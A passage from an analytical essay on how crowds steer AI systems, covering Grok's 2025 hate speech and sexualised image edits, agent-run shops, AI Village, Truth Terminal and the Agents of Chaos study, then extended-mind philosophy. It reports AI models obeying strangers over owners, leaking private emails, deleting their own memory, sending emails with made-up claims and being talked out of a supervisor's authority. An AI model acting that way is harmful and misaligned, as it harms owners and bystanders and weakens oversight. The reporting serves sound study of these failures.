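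The explanation also doesn't fully fit the Steinberg exchange. As PolitiFact describes it, the troll's post insulted dead children and made no claim about Jewish surnames. Grok's antisemitic pattern must have come from somewhere else, perhaps other posts in the thread or its training data. Outside researchers couldn't determine the source. One of them, Messing, considered in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* whether the training data had become more hateful over time, but said it was hard to know without seeing the data. Gradual change in the data also wouldn't easily explain why Grok's behavior changed so suddenly.

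Besides the outdated instructions, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public system prompt over the preceding weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". The line disappeared on the evening of 8 July, according to a copy of The Verge's report on the site techyes. xAI didn't list it among the causes, and similar wording appeared in the revised prompt after the apology, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. The company evidently thought the line was safe on its own. But its statement contains no figures from the ablations, so outsiders can't check how much each instruction contributed or whether the weekend line made the others' effects worse.

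xAI also noted that none of its other services using Grok models were affected. This supports its claim that the model alone wasn't to blame. It doesn't separate the instructions from the crowd, however, because the bot on X was the one that received both. The timing is better evidence. X had plenty of extremist posts before 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the bot's behaviour changed sharply when the instructions did.

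xAI had blamed its own side for two earlier failures that year. In May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the company cited an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, and it had attributed an incident in February to an employee's change, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* recounts.

One effect of the July episode lasted beyond the 16 hours. Users had turned the bot's own word, "MechaHitler", into a meme, and when people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme and gave that as its answer. There is no sign that anyone planned this. Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July that xAI had changed the prompt again.

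### Requests to undress people in photographs

X users could also reply to someone else's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to edit the picture, and the bot would post the result publicly. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews media for families, dates the use of Grok for sexual deepfakes of real people to the summer of 2025. In late December X added a feature that let users alter posted images with one click.

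Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and some asked for the same with photographs of children. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) analysed 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95 percent were replies to other people's posts, and 83 percent of the people asking appeared to be men. Grok complied with simple, direct requests.

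On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it produced in the nine days before.

The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children,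 checking by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. From these they estimated a total of about 23,000.

Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million estimate. The estimate for children is less exact because it rests on only 101 images, and its 95 percent range is about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more than sampling error. The centre counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and situations. It didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs, so the 3 million includes an unknown number of images that show invented people, show people who had consented, or were already sexual before Grok edited them.

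Other researchers counted different things and got different shares.

| | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

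Even the lowest of these figures implies 1.8 million images in nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite a forum for sexual deepfakes that held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X restricted the feature in stages. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on X to paying users. The number of images fell, but Futurism (2026) pointed out that paying users could still undress strangers. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. By then the share of images with minimally dressed people had fallen below 10 percent.

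These limits had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website continued to make sexual images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the centre's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The wave on X peaked within about two weeks, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material remained. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported that in September a Canadian child-protection group found that Grok was still generating banned content.

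In its statements, X mostly blamed the users. A spokesperson warned that people who got illegal material out of Grok would face "the same consequences" as people who uploaded it, according to TechSpot (2026). Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", but the model normally writes that account's replies, so the post may not have been a company statement. Musk denied being aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, according to Robins-Early (2026) in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*.

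It is unclear how many people made the requests, since one person could make hundreds. It is also hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new button, Musk's posts or users copying one another. AI Forensics found many such requests in a sample that began on Christmas Day, so Musk didn't start the practice, though his posts coincided with the sharp rise in requests. None of these reports presents evidence of an organised campaign.

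### How much the crowds contributed

The five cases differ in how many people an offensive output required and in what the operator had recently changed.

| | People needed for one such output | Evidence of coordination | Operator's recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | One | 4chan post urging users to flood it | The launch itself |
| Neuro-sama | One, asking a question | None | Relaunch nine days earlier |
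| Nothing, Forever | None | None | New model, faulty moderation |
| Grok, July 2025 | One to tag it, sometimes with other people's posts | None published | Outdated instructions restored |
| Grok's image edits | One for each image | None | One-click editing |

None of these failures needed coordination, and there is good evidence of it only in Tay's case. People working together could find the bot's weakness sooner and use it more often, which helps explain how Tay became notorious in less than a day. Tay answered almost anyone, so they didn't have to outvote other users or compete for a limited number of replies.

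The image requests came from many users, who could each pick a photograph and get an edited version without agreeing on anything with the others. They probably did influence one another, because the requests and results were public and anyone could copy the wording. This is also the case where "the crowd did it" most accurately describes who asked, since Grok made each image in response to a request, and users usually specified the change they wanted. The phrase explains the scale less well, because the scale rose after X added a button and X's owner joined in, and fell after X restricted the feature.

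Crowd influence does not explain the Nothing, Forever case, and it is a poor explanation for Neuro-sama's remark, which followed a single question from a viewer. It is at best half the explanation for Grok's behavior in July 2025. Users supplied some of the hateful material and kept asking for more, but xAI used its own tests to trace the change to instructions that its software had added overnight.

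## What happened when crowds steered systems that could spend money or act?

Tay and Neuro-sama did damage with words, and Grok with words and pictures. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets and switch the bot off. But when an agent controls money, accounts or tools, a crowd can get it to do things that the operator may not be able to reverse.

A model that can spend money or act works in much the same way as one that only produces text. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes how the agents run in AI Village, a public experiment he helps to organise. The software gives the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists its tools. The model replies in a set format that names a tool, such as one for clicking on a point on the screen or sending a message. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and puts it in the next prompt. The model produces an order for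 a games console as text, just as it produces a joke, and viewers' messages in the context can influence either one. The order has consequences because the operator has connected the model to software that places orders.

Some acts are easier to undo than others. If an agent cuts its prices to zero, the operator can restore them but can't recover the snacks people have already eaten. A shop may take back a console the agent bought, but nobody can unsend an email, and cryptocurrency payments are generally final.

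When an act can't be undone, a crowd needs only one successful attempt to cause it. Suppose 70 people each try once to get an agent to give away its money, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent, but people in a shared channel can copy whatever nearly worked, so the real chance would probably be higher.

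### The newsroom vending machine

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic already ran a similar shop in its own offices with Andon Labs, a start-up that built the hardware and software. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees there had been trying to trick the agent for months and the novelty seemed to be wearing off, so Anthropic wanted adversarial users in a setting it didn't control.

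The agent, a version of Claude, was told to make a profit. It ordered stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. The machine had no locks or sensors, so payment depended on customers' honesty. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the shelves, described the results in an article that To Vima republished.

At first only a handful of colleagues could message the agent, and it kept to its rules. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent over several hours, and it announced a giveaway that was meant to last a day. Another journalist then got it to set every price to zero. Around the same time it ordered a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away when they arrived. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

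Stern writes that colleagues worked on the agent in small groups, but each turning point she describes came from one person. As with Tay, a crowd made it more likely that somebody would find a weakness, but one person could exploit it.

After a week, the organisers switched to a newer model and added a second agent as "CEO" to supervise the first. The supervisor ended the giveaway, and for a while the shopkeeping agent refused price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter behind the first giveaway returned and got both agents to accept that the supervisor's authority had been suspended, and everything was free again.

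Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the shopkeeping agent may have lost track of its goals as its context filled with conversation. An Anthropic manager said the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models the public uses.

The supervisor had a mixed record in Anthropic's own offices too. After Anthropic added it, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which reduced revenue. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the supervisor. The supervisor and the shopkeeping agent ran on the same underlying model, so an argument that worked on one was likely to work on the other. Making the shopkeeping agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them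 helped more than the supervisor did.

In another episode at Anthropic, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way on a name for the supervisor. The shopkeeping agent accepted the claim, which gave one person the influence of many voters. It ended up announcing that a member of staff was the elected chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

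Audience members also prevented mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until another employee told them about the law.

It is unclear from either account who let the PlayStation order through. In Anthropic's offices, the agent had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. If the newsroom's version worked the same way, someone approved the console, the fish and the wine, and could have refused no matter what the journalists told the agent.

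### AI Village

In April 2025, the non-profit Sage launched AI Village. It gave four agents their own computers and email accounts, plus a shared group chat, and asked them to raise money for charity. Anyone watching online could type in the same chat. At launch, Binksmith asked in *Introducing the AI Village* whether viewers would help or hinder the agents.

According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, agents steered by a live audience raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium in their first 30 days. When one agent made up an email address for a donor and then tried to work out why its message wouldn't send, a person had to point out that the address didn't exist. But viewers also got agents to make computer games, watch cat videos and tutor them in maths in Spanish. The organisers brought in chat moderation earlier than planned.

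In late June the agents each ran an online merchandise shop and competed to make the most profit. According to AI Digest, the project's website, viewers flooded the chat on the second day with invented market news, including a 225 percent rise in squirrel merchandise stocks. One agent switched its designs to squirrels and then to bears, and another made a squirrel shirt. Other viewers solved the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and one worked out that an agent couldn't open its shop because the shop's name was too long.

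All four agents made a profit despite the false news. The winner made $126, and AI Digest lists profits of $68, $39 and $22 for the others. The agent that had switched to squirrels and bears came last, but it also spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

Distractions used up computing time that Sage paid for. By June 2026, with more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week, the project cost about $10,000 a month, or roughly $115 per hour of operation. The original four agents presumably cost less.

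The organisers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025. Binksmith says it stayed open until August, while Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says it closed midway through the shop contest, which ended in mid-July. Binksmith says the organisers closed it because newer agents needed less help and they wanted to be confident that the agents' strategies were the agents' own. He mentions the trolling but doesn't give it as the reason. With the chat open, it was hard to tell what the agents would have done by themselves, which also makes it hard to assign blame when something goes wrong.

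The agents later caused trouble without viewers in the chat. During two projects, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens reached a real address. In December an agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you note, and Willison traced the note to the project. The organisers now have to approve any message to someone who hasn't written to the agents first.

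Closing the chat may also have reduced donations. In 2026 much more capable agents repeated the fundraiser and collected only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to people being less excited to follow along, since viewers had given most of the money the year before. She thinks the closed chat and the fading novelty of AI agents were both partly responsible. The newer agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AIs, so comparing the two fundraisers doesn't isolate the audience's effect.

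### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on X and a cryptocurrency wallet. It first posted in June 2024, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. Andy Ayrey identified himself as its creator the following month. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*, the chatbot was initially trained on rambling text from two Claude 3 Opus models and soon began promoting a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme.

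The investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin after an exchange on X. In its conversation with him, the bot proposed a future token (a tradable unit of cryptocurrency) that only people who had engaged with the bot enough could buy. This gave users a financial reason to talk to it, and The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that they quickly began "farming" interactions.

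Posts on X could change how the bot wrote. According to The Defiant, Ayrey said its "spelling gets worse the longer it reads twitter", because it began to imitate what it had seen in that session. This sounds like the ordinary, temporary effect of text in a model's context.

GOAT, a memecoin (a token whose value depends mostly on a joke and the attention it gets), launched on 10 October 2024. An unknown X user had created it and tagged Truth Terminal, which endorsed it, according to CryptoNewz's *Hacker Nets $600K After Hijacking Truth Terminal Founder Andy Ayrey’s X Account* (2024). The tokens' total value rose from $1.8 million to $300 million as the bot posted about them, and later passed $400 million. Ayrey said he had no part in creating GOAT.

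Ayrey had a part in the bot's endorsement of GOAT. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* called the description of GOAT as an AI agent's memecoin "only half true" because Ayrey approved the bot's posts before they went out. Nous Research, an AI company, pointed out that when people relay an AI's posts and control its accounts, outsiders can't easily check which acts were the AI's own.

It isn't clear how much the audience steered Truth Terminal towards GOAT. The bot had been posting about the meme for months before someone named the token after it. The token's creator may only have had to offer the bot something it was already likely to praise. Ayrey could have stopped that praise from being posted.

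Later that month the bot made a spelling mistake that looked human. People on X took it as a sign of fraud. Suspicious traders sold GOAT, and its price fell by nearly 60 percent, to a low of $0.21 on 21 October. Ayrey's explanation was that the bot had picked up its bad spelling from people on X.

The fall cut more than $150 million from GOAT's total market value. That isn't the amount people lost, because market value is the price multiplied by the number of tokens. The price soon recovered to $0.39, so anyone who sold at the bottom missed the gain, and whoever bought from them nearly doubled their money. Ayrey, who approved the posts, disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, so he could profit from the posts' effect on the price.

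### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos* (early 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what happens when people other than an agent's owner give it instructions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, but other people could reach it by email or on Discord, a group chat service.

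Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases, one of which happened after the two weeks, and five others in which the attempt did not succeed.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners if the request didn't look harmful, even when it had no apparent purpose and didn't benefit the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another revealed a Social Security number and bank details that the researchers had planted in a fictional owner's email.

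Some requests led to damage:

- An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a non-owner's secret. The secret stayed on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.
- Someone impersonating an owner got an agent to delete the files that held its memory and instructions.
- Two agents kept up a conversation that a non-owner had started for at least nine days.
- An agent removed people from a Discord server, including one of the researchers.

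In the first case, Shapira and colleagues say in their discussion of responsibility that the agent deleted the owner's "entire mail server", but their detailed account shows that it deleted only its local setup, a nuisance the owner could repair. The leaked emails are a better example of permanent harm, because disclosure to a stranger can't be undone.

Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served. An agent's instructions named its owner, but the model received those instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same context. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. Owners still had some authority when they were present. After a researcher complained, one agent spent more than an hour promising to leave a server, but a single message from its owner made it stay.

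The researchers mostly worked alone, so the study shows what one stranger can do rather than what a crowd can do. Two of its results still suggest that a crowd would do better, because it can approach more agents and make more attempts. Two agents running on the same model received the same request to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. Several researchers also failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

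Contact between agents could help or hurt. The agent that had refused to move the file later warned the other agent, and they settled on a more cautious policy. In another case, an agent adopted rules that a non-owner could secretly edit, then passed them on to a second agent without being asked.

### Who bore the losses

The people who steered these systems rarely bore the losses. The journalists got free snacks, while the shop's losses presumably fell on Anthropic or Andon Labs. In *Agents of Chaos*, the owners lost data and computing power, and one spent time on repairs. Sage paid for the hours its agents spent on viewers' requests. All of these operators had chosen to run an experiment, and they could limit their losses by giving the agents little money or shutting them down.

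Other losses fell on people who neither ran a system nor tried to steer it. If the 124 emails had come from a real inbox, everyone who had written to it would have lost some privacy without having a say in how the owner set up the agent. Traders in GOAT, by contrast, chose to bet on a joke token, but many of them may not have known that a person with a stake in it approved the bot's posts.

Operators have less reason to prevent losses that they don't pay for, and more outsiders are now exposed to such losses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending trial had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. Such businesses have suppliers and customers who never agreed to take part in a test.

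### How well small trials predict real crowds

The journalists and researchers had permission to break things, and ordinary customers would probably make fewer and less inventive attempts. But the prizes were small and the participants' colleagues could see who they were, so an anonymous crowd with real money to gain might try much harder. Anthropic's employees eventually tired of pressing the agent for discounts, but a public system can keep attracting new people.

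The sizes of the losses are also a poor guide to how much a crowd could extract from an agent with a company's bank account. The newsroom's agent lost only about $1,000 partly because it was running a single vending machine.

The trials also don't show how often steering works. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures were possible. They didn't measure how often those failures happened or record every unsuccessful attempt, so their eleven main cases and five failed attempts don't amount to a success rate of eleven in sixteen. Tekofsky similarly calls AI Village an "existence proof", because it ran only one continuing copy of each model, and another copy with different memories might have behaved differently.

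Truth Terminal had the audience most like a real crowd, with many strangers who could make or lose money. It is also the hardest of the four cases to learn from, because Ayrey was an intermediary between the model and the public.

Developers have since released stronger models, which may be harder to steer. Binksmith reports that by June 2026 the agents in AI Village often didn't read or act on incoming emails. That gives strangers less influence over them, but someone who writes to correct a mistake may get no response.

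## Is the audience part of the agent?

Sage closed the AI Village chat to viewers partly to make sure that the agents' strategies were their own. That reason assumes a clear boundary between the agents and the people watching them. The boundary is harder to draw if, as a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind holds, things outside a person's head can be part of that person's mind. If viewers could be part of a streamed character in the same way, blaming the crowd for the character's actions would be odd, much as it would be odd for a person to blame their own memory for what they did.

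### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape on the screen by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds in all, or imagine it turning, which takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so turning it on the screen replaces some of the imagining. Clark and Chalmers draw from this a general rule, known as the parity principle, that something in the world is part of the thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside a head.

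They then apply the rule to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook guides him just as her memory guides her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there.

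The claim that things outside the head can be part of a mind in this way is the extended mind thesis. It would be far too generous if it covered every book a person ever opened, so Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- **Constant use:** when the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
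- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads without checking it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition arguable, because people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also expect no sharp cut-off, and say that the word "belief" fits less and less well as fewer of the conditions are met. In a footnote, they explain that their names are listed in order of how strongly each believed the thesis.

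In principle, other people can be part of a person's mind too. Clark and Chalmers suggest that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. This depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and access.

### A model with people attached

Otto is a human who relies on a notebook, whereas a streamed character would be a model that relies on people. This difference raises a problem, because philosophers disagree about whether a model has any beliefs to extend.

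Chalmers has since proposed a way to postpone that dispute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a "quasi-belief", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat. Congdon rightly objects that such an undemanding definition leaves the interesting question about language models open. It is useful here, though, because the four conditions concern the role that information plays, and a model's quasi-beliefs can depend on outside information whether or not the model has a mind.

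Here is how three kinds of system do on the conditions.

| | Bot answering a stranger once | AI streamer with a regular audience | Game character moved by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | No | Partly: the chat is always there, but most messages get no answer | Yes |
| Easy access | For one reply | Only to messages that the software selects | Yes |
| Automatic endorsement | Sometimes | Sometimes, though the persona also teases and refuses | Yes, the script obeys |
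| Past endorsement | No | Perhaps, for notes saved to memory | No |

The stranger is easy to rule out as part of the agent, even though the bot may well accept whatever the stranger types. Clark and Chalmers say that a guidebook consulted once would hardly give Otto a standing belief, and a single message is much like that guidebook.

A streamer with a regular audience, such as Neuro-sama, is a harder case. If its developer, Vedal, wiped its memory, viewers would presumably still call him "mosquito" in the chat, and the character would pick the nickname up again within a few streams. The fans would have stored something the character had lost, much like the waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes.

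But this works only for material that many fans remember and keep repeating. The software skips nearly all messages, so a particular viewer's knowledge is available only if that viewer is watching, decides to type and gets picked. The character can ask the chat a question, but it can't count on a true answer. It also doesn't simply accept what viewers tell it, and arguing with them is part of the entertainment. Otto, by contrast, needs to be able to rely on what is written in his notebook without disputing it.

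The game character meets three of the four conditions better than the streamer does. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, the character never moved without the players, and the script carried out the commands it selected without evaluating them. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the character's mind extended into the crowd, because the character had no mind or model to extend, and the players made all the decisions. So the conditions assume that a thinker exists and test how tightly something is connected to it.

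### How much the audience makes the persona

An audience can shape a persona a great deal without being part of it. *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel's study of 15 months of Neuro-sama's streams, along with its official fan community on Discord. They asked why the character seems authentic to people who know it is artificial, and concluded that the machine, the developer and the audience create the impression together.

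Some of this happens on streams where Vedal works on the software in public and viewers suggest improvements. On one, Neuro-sama told him it would ignore him if he kept ignoring it, and viewers asked him to let it talk to the chat. On another stream, it asked whether he loved it, and the chat urged him to "say it back".

Viewers can therefore steer the character indirectly. They pressure Vedal, he says something, and if the software passes his words to the model, those words become part of the context for its next reply. Anyone who searched only the viewers' messages for the cause of a later remark would miss this influence.

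It is much harder to say how different the character would be without its fans. Wu and Lingel relied on observation and textual analysis, without taking part themselves, according to the abstract in Lane's *Papers*, a project's reading list. These methods are a good way to find out how fans treat the character, but they can't show what the same model would have said to a different audience, or to none. For example, viewers often debate AI rights in the chat, and on 23 December 2025 the character asked Vedal, "Do you think I'll ever be real?", as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. The theme might have come from the chat, from Vedal's system prompt, or from the many stories about wistful robots in the text that language models learn from.

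Even less is known about training. Lingel said in the school's article that the character's exchanges with the chat "become part of her learning dataset". Vedal curates the training data by hand, and it could include selected chat logs or none. Viewers' messages reach the model's context, but it isn't publicly known whether they also change its weights, and if they do, how often or who chooses the examples.

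Whether viewers' past messages helped train the model matters less to the extended mind thesis than one might expect. Clark and Chalmers apply their argument to things that drive a person's thinking here and now, as distinct from things at the far end of a long causal chain. A chat message that helped train last year's version of a model is at the far end of that chain. If viewers did contribute to training, they would be rather like the model's teachers, who can shape a mind profoundly without being part of it. Viewers typing during the current stream have a stronger claim to be part of the agent.

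### Two objections and a reply

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, prominent critics of the extended mind thesis, accuse its defenders of confusing causes with parts. The metal strip in a thermostat bends when the room warms up, but the bending happens in the strip, not the room. Even a close two-way connection doesn't make one thing part of another. In a tennis match, each player's every move depends on the other's, but a player's opponent isn't part of the player. A streamed character and its chat also influence each other, since each reply prompts new messages and some of those prompt the next reply, but that alone doesn't make them one agent.

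Defenders can answer that they never relied on the connection alone. Otto's notebook counts because it does the job of memory. This is a reasonable defence of the notebook, but it is weaker for an audience. Much of what viewers send is questions, commands and reactions, which a mind would notice and respond to. If we apply the parity principle and imagine the same process inside a head, hundreds of voices a minute, many of them making demands, would seem more like an affliction than a good memory.

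A hostile crowd is even less plausibly part of the agent. A stranger might write a false address in Otto's notebook to get him lost. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a tampered entry, and they decline to give a general answer. Something similar happened in *Agents of Chaos*, where an agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider could secretly edit. The edited rules were never part of what the agent quasi-believed if past endorsement is necessary, but they may have been if the other three conditions are enough. Either way, the outsider was not part of the agent, just as the stranger is not part of Otto.

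Viewers and the text they leave behind are therefore better considered separately. A note that viewers put in a character's persistent memory could meet most of the conditions even if those viewers left months ago, especially if the software looks it up whenever the subject arises and the model repeats it without question.

Other philosophers have added conditions that an audience would find hard to meet. Robert Clowes proposes that a device belongs to someone's mind only if that person can inspect, police and revise it to some extent. Neuro-sama can't do much of this to its viewers. Moderators police the chat, and Vedal chooses the filters between the viewers and the character.

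Shaun Gallagher takes a broader view, arguing that minds extend into social institutions. One of his main examples, developed with Anthony Crisafi, is the legal system. A judge reaches a verdict with the help of statutes, precedents, procedures and other people's arguments. No judge could do all of that alone, so it makes little sense to ask whether the process would count as thinking if it happened in one head. On this view, an outside contribution can be part of thinking because it supplies something the individual lacks.

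The example also weakens the point about hostility. Opposing lawyers try to defeat each other and neither accepts what the other says, yet their contest is part of how a court decides. A livestream also has rules and customs, such as paid messages, votes and running jokes. Viewers who try to trip the character up might be playing their expected part in the show.

I think this is the best argument for including an audience, but it makes them part of something other than the agent. The lawyers belong to the court without becoming part of the judge. By the same reasoning, Neuro-sama's viewers would belong to a show that also includes Vedal, the moderators and the model. A few hundred strangers who arrive from another website to provoke a chatbot also lack a court's rules about who may speak and who is responsible for what. If every useful influence counts as part of a mind, it becomes hard to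 say who isn't part of it, a problem that critics of the extended mind thesis call cognitive bloat.

### Other ways to draw the line

Researchers have also tried to describe agency without asking where a mind stops. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied what people said about Microsoft's Tay. They argue that understanding the bot's collapse requires a notion of "symbiotic agency", which accounts for what people imagine a technology will let them do. Someone who thinks of a bot as a child to teach will send it different messages from someone who thinks of it as a toy to break, and the bot's replies will then encourage one idea or the other.

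This describes Tay's day on Twitter better than an account that blames one party. But the evidence is people's remarks about Tay, which can help show how they understood the bot. They can't show whether those people were part of it. The word "symbiotic" doesn't imply that they were, since two organisms can live in symbiosis and remain separate.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test for agents in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. To look for one, a researcher changes the rule that links an action to its result and checks whether the way the action is chosen also changes.

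If someone had secretly swapped the left and right buttons in Twitch Plays Pokémon, the players would have seen the character walking the wrong way and, after some confusion, typed the opposite commands. The script would have kept passing commands to the game as before. By this test, there is agency among the players but none in the script.

Several participants in an AI stream could count as agents under this test. If the character's insults began to drive viewers away, Vedal might rewrite the system prompt, and regulars might start goading the character into behaving differently. The model might also adapt if its context showed that people were leaving. The result depends heavily on the period a researcher considers. A model with fixed weights may hardly adapt in an evening, but over a year its developer can retrain it in response to viewers' reactions. Even a mouse looking for cheese would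 pass the test, so passing it isn't enough to make something responsible for what it does.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers considers a different question, which is what a person is talking to in a conversation with a chatbot. He answers that it is a quasi-agent tied to the memory of a particular conversation. The weights and the hardware are poor candidates, because the weights are only numbers until a computer runs them and one conversation may move between machines. He settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which can exist on several servers around the world and still be one cart with the same contents.

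The hundreds of people who send messages in a livestream thread aren't part of the thread, because a thread is made of processing steps, and the viewers' words are only in the history that each step inherits. Similarly, remembering what other guests said at a dinner party doesn't make them part of you. On X, Grok answers in many separate conversations, so by Chalmers's account there would be many quasi-agents called Grok. The one that praised Hitler in one thread would be distinct from the one that was answering a question about football in another.

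*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) probably gives users the largest role of any of these accounts. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character exists between the user and the model. The user keeps a running idea of what the character wants and believes, the model does something similar for the user, and each adjusts to what the other says. The character can survive a change of model partway through the conversation if the new model can carry on in the same way.

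Keeling and Street base this on a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that something has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best compact way to predict what it will do. They compare a chatbot with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Wilson does nothing unless something pushes it, so two castaways guessing its opinions would have no reason to agree, whereas two people who disagree about how a chatbot will respond can ask it and find out. Keeling and Street also consider Dungeons & Dragons, where knowing the players is enough to predict their characters. The characters may seem to have minds, but there is no need to attribute any to them beyond the players' own. They think a chatbot's character has no comparable player behind it.

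Keeling and Street count two separate minds in a conversation, the user's and the character's, and neither is part of the other. They write about one user at a time, but their account would also fit a crowd, with many people helping to sustain one character.

Their account also distinguishes two ways a crowd might turn a character nasty. If months of goading gradually make it ruder, it is plausibly the same character with a changed personality, just as an adult is the same person they were as a child. If someone types a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions) and the personality changes at once, a new character may have replaced the old one. Congdon goes further, arguing that if one instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, it isn't very helpful to call them beliefs at all. "Neuro-sama has become a bigot" might be a fair description after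 a slow change, but it would be a poor one of thirty seconds of output that followed a trick.

### From boundary to blame

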